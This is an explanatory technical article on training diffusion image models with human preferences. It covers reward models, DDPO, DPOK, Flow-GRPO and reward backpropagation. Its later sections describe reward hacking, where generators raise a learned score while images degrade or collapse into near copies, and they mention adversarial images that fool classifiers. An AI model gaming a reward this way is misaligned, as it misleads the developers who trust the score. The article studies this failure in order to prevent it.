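# Preference optimisation for diffusion models: reward models, paired human labels and the methods that avoid both

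## What does it mean to train an image or video model on human preferences?

Preference optimisation is a stage of training in which developers adjust a generative model so that people like its outputs better. It follows pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to imitate a large collection of examples. Developers first used preference optimisation widely on large language models, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). From 2023, researchers applied it to models that turn a written prompt into an image or video.

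A model pretrained on a large collection of images learns from both good and bad pictures, and will produce both. For example, Stable Diffusion, an openly available text-to-image model, often produced deformed hands. To reduce this fault, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2023) sorted 1,000 pictures of hands by eye in each of five rounds of training (*Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model*). They relied on human judgement because they knew of no automatic method that could reliably tell a normal hand from a deformed one.

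Most accounts of the field describe two ways to train an image generator on human preferences. In the first, developers train a reward model, a network that learns from human judgements to score an image for a given prompt, and then train the generator to raise that score. In the second, they train the generator directly on a fixed set of image pairs in which people have marked the better one. This description is useful, but it combines several decisions that a developer can make separately. To see which ones, it helps to know what the generator does and what "raising the score" means mathematically.

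### How a diffusion model makes an image

A diffusion model turns random noise into an image by removing the noise in many steps. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that such models could produce high-quality images, and their recipe is still the standard starting point. It begins by spoiling real images in a controlled way:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

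Here x₀ is the clean image, ε is random Gaussian noise of the same size, and ᾱₜ is a number that falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the step t runs from 1 to T. Ho and his co-authors used 1,000 steps. With their settings, the image has a weight of about 0.28 at the halfway point, against 0.96 for the noise, and a weight below 0.01 at the last step.

The formula jumps straight to any noise level, so training can skip the steps in between. The training program picks an image, a step and a draw of noise, mixes them, and has the network estimate the noise in the mixture. It then changes the network's weights θ to shrink the squared error:

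L(θ) = E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t, c)‖² ]

E is the average over images, steps and noise draws, and c is the prompt, an extra input that text-to-image models add. Ho and colleagues derived this loss from a bound on the likelihood of the data, then dropped the bound's weights on different noise levels. This made the likelihood slightly worse but the pictures much better. On a standard set of small photographs, a measure of distance from real images fell from 13.51 to 3.17.

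To generate, the program starts from pure noise and repeats one update until it reaches t = 0:

xₜ₋₁ = (1/√αₜ) · ( xₜ − (1 − αₜ)/√(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε_θ(xₜ, t, c) ) + σₜ · z

with αₜ = ᾱₜ/ᾱₜ₋₁ and z a fresh draw of noise. Each update subtracts part of the estimated noise and adds a little new randomness. One big jump would not do. Many clean images are compatible with a very noisy one, and even a perfect network can only predict their average, which is a blur, as Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, explain. Early steps therefore settle the overall layout and later steps fill in detail. Faster samplers manage with far fewer than 1,000 steps; Yang and his co-authors used 20.

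Flow-matching models include Flux and Stable Diffusion 3, and papers such as *ConceptAttention* (2025) call them diffusion models for convenience. Instead of the noise, they predict a velocity, which is the direction and speed at which a partly noisy image should move. *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the common "rectified flow" version, in which noise and image lie at the ends of a straight line and the velocity is the image minus the noise.

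### The generator as a policy

The noise-prediction loss does not measure whether people like the picture. To train for that, researchers treat the generator as a policy, which in reinforcement learning is a rule for choosing actions. At each step, the generator takes the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image as inputs, and its action is to produce the next, slightly cleaner image. That image is drawn at random from a bell curve around the network's prediction, so the probability of each possible action is easy to calculate.

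The exact probability of a finished image is hard to compute, because countless noise paths end in the same image and all of their probabilities would have to be added up. The probability of a single step is easy to compute, but the result of that step can be hard to judge. People can assess a finished image, but Yang and colleagues point out that even an expert struggles to assess one that still looks like static. Much of the engineering in this field therefore goes into connecting the probabilities of single steps to people's judgements of finished images.

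Developers usually keep a reference model, a frozen copy of the generator from before preference training, to limit how far the policy moves from it. In their experiments with human judges, Yang and his co-authors instead replaced the reference after every round with the newest version of the policy, which limits how far the policy moves in each round but not in total.

### From choices to scores

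Human feedback often takes the form of comparisons. A person sees two outputs for one prompt and picks the better, the "winner", over the "loser"; the two outputs with their label make up a preference pair. To turn such choices into scores, most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparison from 1952. It supposes that every image x has a hidden score r(x) for the prompt, and that the chance of a person preferring image A to image B is

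P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / ( exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) ) = σ( r(A) − r(B) )

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)). Equal scores give even odds. A lead of 1 gives the better image a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to the score of every image for a prompt changes nothing, and comparisons within prompts cannot establish whether the best picture of a cat deserves a higher score than the best picture of a bridge.

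A reward model is a network that estimates r. Its training loss for one pair is −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), which shrinks as the winner's lead grows. The worse the network ranks a pair, the larger the gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference. Its magnitude is 0.12 when the winner leads by 2 and 0.88 when the winner trails by 2. When several people have judged the same pair, the label can be the fraction who chose each image, and Lai and colleagues show that the loss is then lowest when the network's predicted win rates match the observed ones.

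The model is convenient, but it ranks all images for a prompt on a single scale, so it cannot represent cases where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It also reduces composition, realism and beauty to one number. *SAIL* (2026) describes this as a particular weakness for images, where a single reward model often misses some of the qualities that people weigh.

### The objective and its solution

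Given a score, the obvious aim would be to make its average as high as possible. Taken literally, that aim would have the generator produce one top-scoring image per prompt, over and over. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for departing from the reference model:

maximise E[ r(x) ] − β · KL( p ‖ p_ref )

The average is over images x drawn from the policy's distribution p. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p(x)/p_ref(x)) over the same images. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. The number β sets how heavily the objective penalises this difference. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, a paper about language models, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) justify the penalty as a way to keep outputs varied and to keep the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate.

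This objective has an exact solution:

p*(x) = p_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. The proof takes one line of rearrangement. Substituting p* into the objective turns it into β·log Z − β·KL(p ‖ p*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only when p equals p*.

Suppose that for some prompt the reference model can produce only three images.

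| Image | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.20 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

With β = 1, the weights before normalising are 0.5, 0.3 × 2.72 and 0.2 × 7.39, which sum to 2.79. Dividing each weight by that sum gives the fourth column. The average reward rises from 0.70 under the reference to 1.35, at a divergence of 0.32. Halving β raises the average reward to 1.76, but the divergence almost triples, to 0.92, and four in five images are the same picture. As β grows, the policy approaches the reference.

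The solution only reweights the reference model's probabilities, so an image with zero reference probability keeps zero probability whatever its score. The penalty protects well against small errors in the reward model but rather poorly against large ones. Because the reward is in an exponent, a high enough score can give even a very unlikely image most of the probability. If the example included a fourth picture that the reference model makes once in a thousand tries, and the reward model mistakenly scored it at 10, that picture would end up with about 89% of the probability at β = 1.

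Nobody can compute Z for a real generator, because it would require a sum over every possible image, so training has to approach p* indirectly. One method is the policy gradient, a reinforcement learning update that makes steps more likely when their result scored well. Another is direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which Rafailov and colleagues solve the formula for r so that they can train the policy on pairs without a separate reward model. Diffusion-DPO adapts DPO to diffusion models. In that setting, the penalty covers the whole denoising path because the probabilities of the steps can be calculated, while that of the final image cannot.

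### Who judges, whose samples, and whether in pairs

People usually distinguish these two approaches by whether they use an explicit reward model. Writing about language models, He, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Ultra-DPO* that this hides a deeper difference in where the judgements come from and which outputs they are about. For images, we can ask the same two questions and also whether the judgements come in pairs.

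The judge may be a person, a learned model or a hand-written rule. For example, DDPO, an early method for training diffusion models by reinforcement learning, rewarded images whose files compress well. A rule like this measures file size exactly, but few people choose pictures by file size, so it is mainly useful for testing an algorithm.

Training is on-policy when the judged samples come from the current policy or a very recent copy of it, and off-policy when they come from another source, such as an older model, other models or photographs. Online training collects new samples or feedback as it goes, whereas offline training uses a dataset fixed beforehand. On-policy and online usually go together, but they do not mean the same thing. For example, a team might sample pairs from its own starting model, have people label them, and then train offline. The data match the policy at the first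 update but match it less with every later one, and *SAIL* treats this growing mismatch as a central difficulty in aligning diffusion models. Often the data do not match even at the start, because the team has reused a public dataset made with another model. For that case, Rafailov and his co-authors suggest first training the reference model on the winners, to bring it closer to the source of the data.

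A judge can compare two images, call a single image good or bad, or give it a score. Scores are easy to convert into pairs, since the image with the higher score wins, but the conversion loses the size of the gap. Converting pairs into scores or good/bad labels is harder, because the winner of a pair may still be a poor image.

Published methods cover every combination of these choices. In D3PO, from Yang and his co-authors, and *HERO*, from Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues (2024), people judge images from the policy as it trains. D3PO uses pairs, while HERO uses labels on individual images. Diffusion-DPO used a fixed set of more than 851,000 human-labelled pairs, according to the survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025), and a variant with labels from an AI system performed comparably. Diffusion-KTO, introduced in *Aligning Diffusion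 Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024), needs only a good-or-bad human label for each image. DPOK takes its reward from models trained on large collections of human preferences, according to *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025). Diffusion LAIR, from *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026), learns offline from groups of images with reward scores. Online DPO, a method from language models, covers the remaining combination by using a reward model to pick the winner between two fresh outputs.

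| Who judges | Whose samples | In pairs | Not in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Current policy | D3PO | HERO |
| People | Fixed set | Diffusion-DPO | Diffusion-KTO |
| Learned model | Current policy | Online DPO | DPOK |
| Learned model | Fixed set | Diffusion-DPO with AI feedback | Diffusion LAIR |

Some of these placements are approximate. In HERO, a person marks images as good, bad or best, but a small network trained on those marks produces the scores used for the update, so the judgements come partly from a learned model. In D3PO's experiments on deformed figures, annotators marked only the bad images, and the pairs were then formed by assuming that any unmarked image was better than any marked one.

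The table also doesn't show how unequal the combinations are in practice. Feedback on new samples normally needs an automatic judge, because a generator in training makes images much faster than people can look at them. That judge learned from one collection of images and must score others, which differ more from that collection the further the policy moves. Human labels avoid this source of error, but they are sound only for the samples that people saw, and those may have little in common with what the policy produces after a few thousand updates. Having people judge fresh samples would remove both problems, but it takes a lot of human work. For one experiment on how well images match their prompts, Yang and his co-authors generated 4,000 pairs in each of ten rounds, 40,000 in all, and used 16 evaluators. Hiranaka and colleagues needed only about 500 items of feedback, though for one narrow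 task at a time.

He and his co-authors looked for both kinds of failure in language models, using a public set of human comparisons between chatbot replies, and found clear signs of only one. As DPO training moved the policy away from the reference model, it kept getting better at predicting human choices between unseen pairs of other models' replies, but the win rate of its own replies against the reference model's rose to a peak and then fell. With reinforcement learning on a reward model, reward and win rate rose together over the range they tested. But while both policies were still close to the reference, DPO had the higher win rate for the same divergence, as one would expect if direct human labels are the better guide near the data. They add that a faulty reward model can limit the gains without ever causing a visible drop, so a rising curve does not show that the reward model is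 sound.

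## How does reinforcement learning with a reward model work?

A reward model gives a finished image a score, and training has to turn that score into a change in the generator's weights. The usual tool is the policy gradient. Write J(θ) for E[ r(x₀, c) ], the average score of the images that the generator makes with weights θ. A small change in the weights affects J only by making some images more likely and others less likely, and calculus turns this into a formula that a program can estimate from samples:

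∇J = E[ r(x₀, c) · ∇ log p_θ(x₀ | c) ]

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest. The program draws some images, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make each image more likely in proportion to its score. It uses only the score, so the reward can come from a neural network, a file size or a person.

For a diffusion model, the log-probability of a finished image, log p_θ(x₀ | c), is too hard to compute. Language models do not have this problem, because the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its words.

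### Treating each denoising step as an action

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, got round this by using the probability of the whole denoising path. Their method is DDPO, short for denoising diffusion policy optimisation. The score depends only on where a path ends, so the average score over paths equals the average over images. The probability of a path is also easy to write down: it is the probability of the starting noise, which does not depend on the weights, times the probability of each step. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

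∇J = E[ r(x₀, c) · Σₜ ∇ log p_θ(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) ]

The only approximation here is the averaging over a limited number of samples. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) independently reached the same expression in *DPOK*.

This makes denoising a Markov decision process, a chain of choices in which each choice depends only on the current state. The state is the network's input (prompt, step number and noisy image), the action is the next image, xₜ₋₁, and the reward is zero until the last step, when it equals r(x₀, c).

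If μ_θ is the sampler's update before it adds noise, and σₜ is the fixed width of the bell curve around it, the log-probability of an action is

log p_θ(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) = −‖xₜ₋₁ − μ_θ‖² / (2σₜ²) + constant

The difference xₜ₋₁ − μ_θ is the random noise that the sampler added at that step. When the image scores well, the update moves the network's prediction towards where the noise pushed the sample. Most of the noise added while generating a single image has little to do with its score, so the program averages the updates over hundreds of images.

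Black and his co-authors also subtract from each score the running average for the same prompt, then divide by the running standard deviation. The subtraction makes images that score below average less likely. Without it, a reward that is always positive would make every sampled image more likely, by different amounts.

The plain formula holds only for paths drawn with the current weights, so after one update the program would have to discard its images and make new ones. A second version of DDPO gets several updates from each batch. It multiplies the gradient of every step by the ratio of that step's new probability to its old one:

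∇J = E[ r(x₀, c) · Σₜ ρₜ · ∇ log p_θ(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) ], with ρₜ = p_θ(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) / p_old(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c)

This correction, known as importance sampling, becomes inaccurate once the policy has moved far from the one that made the images. DDPO therefore borrows a safeguard from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. With A for the normalised score, the program maximises

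min( ρₜ · A, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. Once a step from a good image has become more likely by a fraction ε, it stops contributing to the gradient, and the same happens to a step from a bad image that has become less likely by that much. Black and colleagues had to set ε to 0.0001, far smaller than is usual in reinforcement learning. They drew 256 images per round and made four updates with them. This did slightly better than the plain version, which makes one.

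Most text-to-image samplers use classifier-free guidance, which strengthens the influence of the prompt by combining two predictions, one made with the prompt and one without. When only the prediction with the prompt was trained, the images deteriorated rapidly after the first round. Training the combined prediction solved this problem.

### Why not simply retrain on the best images?

An older approach, reward-weighted regression, keeps the ordinary denoising loss. The program generates images, gives each a weight that rises with its score, and trains the model on the weighted set. A common weight is exp(r/β), up to a constant. Multiplying the reference model's probabilities by this weight gives the optimum p*, so weighted images from the reference model can stand in for samples from p*. Maximising their exact likelihood would move the model towards p*. But the denoising loss comes from a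 bound on the likelihood, and Black and his co-authors conclude that the method has no firm theoretical basis for diffusion models and optimises the reward only very approximately.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, DDPO reached a higher reward than reward-weighted regression for the same number of scored images. This held for all three rewards tested: small files, large files, and a high score from the LAION aesthetic predictor, which was trained on 176,000 human ratings. The comparison was uneven because DDPO drew 256 new images per round, while reward-weighted regression drew 10,000 and made 400 updates on them. A further test therefore varied how often reward-weighted regression drew new images. Sampling more often improved its results up to a point and then worsened them, and it didn't match DDPO at any setting. Fresher samples can therefore explain only part of DDPO's lead.

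Both methods depend on the generator producing good images by chance. In another experiment, the vision-language model LLaVA described each image, and the reward measured how closely the description matched the prompt. The pretrained generator never succeeded on "a dolphin riding a bike", so training on that prompt alone would have had almost nothing to reinforce. The generator improved on this prompt because it was also training on easier prompts about other animals and activities.

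### Keeping the policy near the reference model

DDPO has no penalty for moving away from the reference model. Black and his co-authors looked through the saved versions of each model and picked the last one before its images began to deteriorate. DPOK adds a KL penalty instead. Nobody can compute the divergence between the two models' finished images, so Fan and colleagues penalise an upper bound on it, the sum of the divergences at each step:

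KL( p_θ(x₀) ‖ p_ref(x₀) ) ≤ Σₜ E[ KL( p_θ(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ) ‖ p_ref(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ) ) ]

Each term on the right compares two Gaussians with the same variance and equals ‖μ_θ − μ_ref‖² / (2σₜ²). To compute it, the program runs both networks on the same noisy image and squares the difference between their predictions. The bound can be loose because the penalty is positive even when the two models produce the same images through different intermediate steps.

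Fan and his co-authors tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ImageReward, a reward model trained on human assessments of images. When they trained the generator on the prompt "A green colored rabbit" without the KL penalty, it produced over-saturated colours and unnatural shapes. With the penalty, both ImageReward and a separate aesthetic score stayed high. They also compared DPOK with reward-weighted training on four prompts, giving each method 20,000 images per prompt and its own KL penalty. Eight raters preferred DPOK's images for both prompt match and quality. Training on 104 prompts at once raised the average ImageReward score from 0.22 to 0.55 and left the aesthetic score almost unchanged, at 5.43 compared with 5.39 before training.

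It is unclear from these results whether the KL penalty is needed. Without it, DDPO scored higher than DPOK's published results after the same number of images, using one model for all four prompts, whereas DPOK trained a separate model for each. But within 25,000 images, DDPO's aesthetic score had begun to fall on one prompt, "four wolves in the park". Black et al. cite earlier work suggesting that a KL penalty may achieve no more than early stopping.

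### Adding randomness to flow models

DDPO and DPOK rely on a sampler that adds noise at every step. The flow-matching models that later became dominant normally use a deterministic sampler, so the path to the image is fixed once the model has its starting noise. This is a problem for policy gradients because the model explores very little and the step probabilities needed for the ratio ρₜ take a lot of computation.

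Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, solved both by changing the sampler. In their notation, a partly noisy image is xₜ = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁, where x₁ is pure noise, and t runs from 1 down to 0 during sampling. The network predicts the velocity v, here the noise minus the image. The usual sampler follows an ordinary differential equation (ODE), an equation of motion with no randomness, by repeatedly subtracting v·Δ for a small step Δ. Flow-GRPO uses a stochastic differential equation (SDE), which includes random motion:

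xₜ₋Δ = xₜ − v·Δ − (σₜ²/2t)·ε̂·Δ + σₜ·√Δ·z, with ε̂ = xₜ + (1 − t)·v

The second term is the old update. The last term adds fresh noise z, and the term before it removes a little extra noise to compensate. The network's estimate of the noise in the image is ε̂ = xₜ + (1 − t)·v, which equals x₁ if v is exactly x₁ − x₀. The noise in xₜ has variance t². To first order, the extra removal lowers this variance by σₜ²Δ, and the fresh noise raises it by the same amount.

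At every noise level, the new sampler therefore produces the same overall distribution of partly noisy images as the old one, although each individual path is now random. Researchers say that the two samplers have "the same marginals". Liu and his co-authors prove this with the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how a probability distribution changes over time. With real networks and steps of finite size, the match is only approximate, but at 40 steps they could see no difference between images from the two samplers.

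Each step is now a draw from a normal distribution, so the ratio ρₜ is easy to compute. The KL penalty reduces to a weighted squared difference between the two models' velocities. The amount of noise has to be tuned. In a test on rendering text, adding more noise sped up learning up to a point, but far too much ruined the images, which left every reward at zero and made training fail.

Developers usually return to the deterministic sampler after training. The two samplers are guaranteed to have equal marginals for the pretrained model, but not after reinforcement learning, which changes the network using only the score of the final image. *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (Sheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured the resulting drop in reward. In one DDPO run, ImageReward rose from 0.32 to 0.92 with the random sampler and to 0.84 with the deterministic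 one, so the deterministic sampler kept most of the gain. The gap also narrowed as training went on. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) avoids the mismatch by using the deterministic sampler during training.

### Scoring images against their group

PPO usually trains a second network to predict the expected reward, and judges each sample against that prediction. Flow-GRPO uses GRPO, which saves memory by dropping the second network. The generator makes a group of G images for one prompt, and each image's advantage is its score relative to the others:

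Aᵢ = ( Rᵢ − mean(R) ) / std(R)

Suppose four images score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5, so the deviations are −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. Their squares average 0.05, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, about 0.224. Dividing each deviation by the standard deviation gives the first row below.

| Scores in the group | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
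| 0.366, 0.367, 0.368, 0.369 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The program uses these advantages in place of the normalised score in the clipped objective, averages the result over all images and steps, and subtracts the KL penalty. If an image has a positive advantage, training makes every step of its path more likely.

When all the scores are equal, every advantage is zero, so the reward has no effect on the update. A small constant in the denominator avoids dividing by zero. A prompt on which every image fails therefore takes as much compute to sample as any other but adds no reward signal.

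The second row comes from *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Reward differences of a thousandth may be only noise in the reward model, but after division they count as much as differences of a fifth. Their method instead divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch and shrinks small advantages relative to large ones. On the 12-billion-parameter model FLUX.1 Dev, it scored 0.67 on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether an image shows the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions, while the standard method scored 0.54. Liu and colleagues list the same model at 0.66 before any such training, so most of the gap comes from the standard method lowering the model's score.

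*Expand and Prune* (Ge, Huang et al., 2025) found that many images in a group score close to the group's average and so have little effect on the update. Training on the 12 of 24 images with the most widely spread scores worked better than training on all 24.

### What Flow-GRPO achieved

Liu and his co-authors trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with groups of 24 images, using 10 denoising steps in training and 40 in testing. Its GenEval accuracy rose from 63% to 95%. On prompts that asked for a sign with given words, text accuracy rose from 59% to 92%.

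The rewards behind both figures were calculated by rules from the output of recognition software, without a model of human preference. For counting, the reward was 1 minus the relative error in the number of objects. For text, it was 1 minus the ratio of character edits needed to characters requested, with a minimum of zero. A sign that should read "OPEN" but reads "OPFN" would earn 0.75. Such rewards are harder to satisfy by accident than a learned score, and the two results mainly show that the algorithm can optimise a well-defined target. In a third experiment the reward was PickScore, a model trained on human comparisons of images, whose scale has no simple meaning. The average score rose from 21.72 to 23.31.

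In the experiments, the model reached 95% on GenEval with or without the KL penalty. An automatic measure of image quality on other prompts fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty but only to 4.01 with it, although training with the penalty took longer. For these rewards, the penalty allowed the model to reach high accuracy while maintaining image quality, which stopping early did not.

### The cost of sampling, and credit for single steps

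Ordinary diffusion training runs the network once per image, at one random noise level, but reinforcement learning has to generate the images first. In DDPO, generating a round of 256 images at 50 steps each takes 12,800 denoising steps. The program must then go back over each step to compute its gradient, and the whole round produces four updates to the model. A run of 50,000 images took about four hours on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips.

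Flow-GRPO reduces this computation by generating training images in 10 denoising steps instead of the full 40, so a group of 24 images takes 240 steps rather than 960. The images are visibly worse, with blurred details and shifted colours, but the update depends only on which images are better than others in their group. Training became more than four times faster and reached the same final reward. Cutting to five steps brought no consistent further gain.

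Later variants reduce computation further by selecting which steps or images to use. *FlowSE-GRPO* (2026), which applies the idea to speech, describes how MixGRPO and Flow-GRPO-Fast add noise only within a short window of steps and train only on those. The remaining steps are deterministic and need no gradient. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026), a survey of more than 200 papers, reports that a faster version of MixGRPO cut training time by 71% at comparable quality. E-GRPO merges steps whose outcome is nearly certain. SuperFlow generates more images for prompts whose scores vary widely and fewer for the rest. Ge and his co-authors start with 48 images, preview the results partway through, and abandon all but 12, which made training 1.26 times as fast as Flow-GRPO with a higher final PickScore. Some newer methods, such as DiffusionNFT, do not use policy gradients.

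A second inefficiency is that all the steps of an image share one advantage. If an image has a good layout and a badly drawn face, the steps that settled the layout get the same advantage as those that drew the face. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) addresses this problem, as do several other papers. TreeGRPO and BranchGRPO let several paths split off from the same partly noisy image. Since the branches share everything up to the split, differences in their scores must come from what happened afterwards. Sharing the early steps also saves computation, and the survey reports a 2.4-fold speed-up for TreeGRPO. DenseGRPO predicts the finished image after every step, scores each prediction, and credits the step with the change in score. VGPO trains a function to estimate the value of each intermediate state, which brings back something like the extra network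 that GRPO removed.

A weakness of DenseGRPO's approach is that a finished image predicted from a very noisy one is blurred, and the reward model may not have been trained on images like it. The published gains are also hard to rank. In its account of DenseGRPO, the survey gives Flow-GRPO a GenEval score of 0.71, far below the 0.95 in the original paper, so the settings evidently differ and percentage improvements from different papers cannot be compared directly.

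### Following the reward model's own gradient

All of these methods use the reward model as a source of numbers. But a reward model is itself a neural network, so a program can calculate how its score would change if any pixel changed. By the chain rule of calculus, it can then trace that effect back through the denoising steps to the generator's weights:

dr/dθ = ∂r/∂x₀ · dx₀/dθ

Reward backpropagation calculates how to change every part of an image to increase its reward. A policy gradient instead works by trial and error, using only a single reward score for each image. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduces a version called DRaFT, which raised the LAION aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO.

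Tracing an effect backwards takes a lot of memory, because the program needs the intermediate results of every layer at every denoising step. *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) estimated that Stable Diffusion would need about 1 terabyte for a single image with 50 steps. Two measures reduced this to 15 gigabytes, which fits on one graphics processor. The first, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, which roughly halved the memory needed. The second, gradient checkpointing, stores only some of the intermediate results and recomputes the others when needed, which roughly doubles the computation per training step.

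The methods differ mainly in how far back through the denoising steps they trace the reward score. ReFL, the earliest, stops at a random late step, predicts the finished image in one jump, and traces the score back through that jump alone. DRaFT can trace it through the whole chain or only the last K steps. AlignProp picks the number of steps at random for each update. When Prabhudesai and colleagues, who developed AlignProp, used the full chain for every update, the model was making the same image for every prompt within two passes through the training data.

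The two teams disagree about passing gradients through only the last few denoising steps. Clark and his co-authors got the best reward for their computing budget by using the last step alone, and found that gradients could grow out of control over the full chain. They improved the one-step version by adding noise to the finished image several times, denoising each copy in one step, and averaging the gradients. Prabhudesai and his co-authors object that short chains neglect the early steps, which determine what the picture contains. Both teams could be right for different rewards, since the last step can change texture and colour more than the number of objects. The model uses the same weights at every step, though, so an update calculated at the last step also changes the earlier ones.

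Reward backpropagation works only if the reward is differentiable, meaning that it changes smoothly with the image. A person's verdict is not differentiable, and neither is a rule that counts detected objects. Clark and colleagues argue that many rewards are differentiable or have a differentiable substitute, and that policy gradient methods do not use the reward's gradient even when it is available.

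The reward gradient also leads more directly to the reward model's mistakes. A policy gradient can reinforce only images that the sampler has produced, and random sampling may take a long time to produce an odd pattern that the reward model overrates. The reward gradient shows which pixel changes raise the score, whether or not a person would see an improvement. Attackers use the same calculation to construct images that fool a classifier, and Clark and his co-authors list such adversarial images among DRaFT's possible uses. The basic objectives of DRaFT and AlignProp also have no KL penalty to limit how far the model moves from its original version. In the aesthetic experiment, the images improved at first and then collapsed into near copies of one high-scoring picture, a case of reward hacking. Clark and his co-authors see some value in reaching that point quickly, because a developer has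 to find the gap between the score and the intended quality before repairing the reward model.

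## Why do reward models fail on the images they are used to train?

Training moves the generator towards images unlike those its reward model learned from. The reward model still scores these images, but its training data contains no human judgements of similar ones. Reward hacking occurs when the scores keep rising while the images stop improving or get worse.

### How reward models learn to score images

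Most reward models start from a network that already relates pictures to text. PickScore and HPSv2 (the second version of the Human Preference Score) start from CLIP, which turns an image and a caption into two lists of numbers that are similar when the caption fits the image. Further training on preference pairs, using the Bradley–Terry model, turns this similarity into a preference score. ImageReward also learns from human preferences but starts from BLIP, which relates parts of the image to words in the prompt before producing a score.

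Newer reward models start from vision-language models, larger networks that can answer written questions about a picture. HPSv3 (2025) brought this change to the HPS series and added real photographs to the training images. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to get a score from such a model. LLaVA-Reward trains an extra scoring layer on preference pairs, while UnifiedReward generates the score directly. VQAScore uses the probability that the model gives a particular answer to a question about the image.

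Reward models are usually tested on pairs of images they were not trained on, by how often they give the higher score to the image people preferred. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four models on pairs from two collections. CLIP, with no preference training, was right 60% of the time and HPS 73%, while two newer models, ICT and HP, were each right about 88% of the time. ICT and one of the collections came from earlier work by the same lead author, so the test may favour the newer models.

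### Why accuracy on test pairs is not enough

Accuracy is an average over test pairs, which usually come from the same sources as the training pairs. If a fault appears in one image in a thousand, about 0.2% of random pairs contain it, so a reward model that always overrates it loses at most 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. Accuracy also does not measure the size of the score difference, which affects the optimum of the training objective exponentially.

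Suppose the generator in the earlier three-image example can also produce an artefact, a picture of a person with three arms. The reference model makes this picture once in a thousand tries. People would score it 0, but the reward model scores it 8.

| Image | Reference probability | Score from people | Reward | Optimum, β = 2 | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.499 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.09 | below 0.01 |
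| B | 0.300 | 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.14 | below 0.01 |
| C | 0.200 | 2 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.26 | below 0.01 |
| Artefact | 0.001 | 0 | 8 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.998 |

With β = 1, the weights before normalising are 0.499, 0.3 × 2.72, 0.2 × 7.39 and 0.001 × 2,981. They sum to 5.77, and the artefact accounts for 2.98 of that, or 52%. With β = 2, the artefact's reward multiplies its probability by only 55, and its share is about 3%. With β = 0.5, the multiplier is almost 9 million and its share is 99.8%.

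The average reward is 0.71 under the reference model and rises to 1.27, 4.78 and 7.99 as β falls. The average score people would give rises from 0.70 to 0.99, then falls to 0.65 and finally to almost zero, so a developer who watched only the reward would think the model was still improving.

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, write the same relationship as a ratio between two images:

p\*(x₁) / p\*(x₂) = ( p_ref(x₁) / p_ref(x₂) ) · exp( (r(x₁) − r(x₂)) / β )

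The artefact is 200 times rarer than image C under the reference model, so it overtakes C when its reward exceeds C's by more than β · ln 200, or about 5.3β. Its reward is 6 higher than C's, which is enough at β = 1 but not at β = 2. The KL penalty can therefore offset scoring errors up to a size proportional to β.

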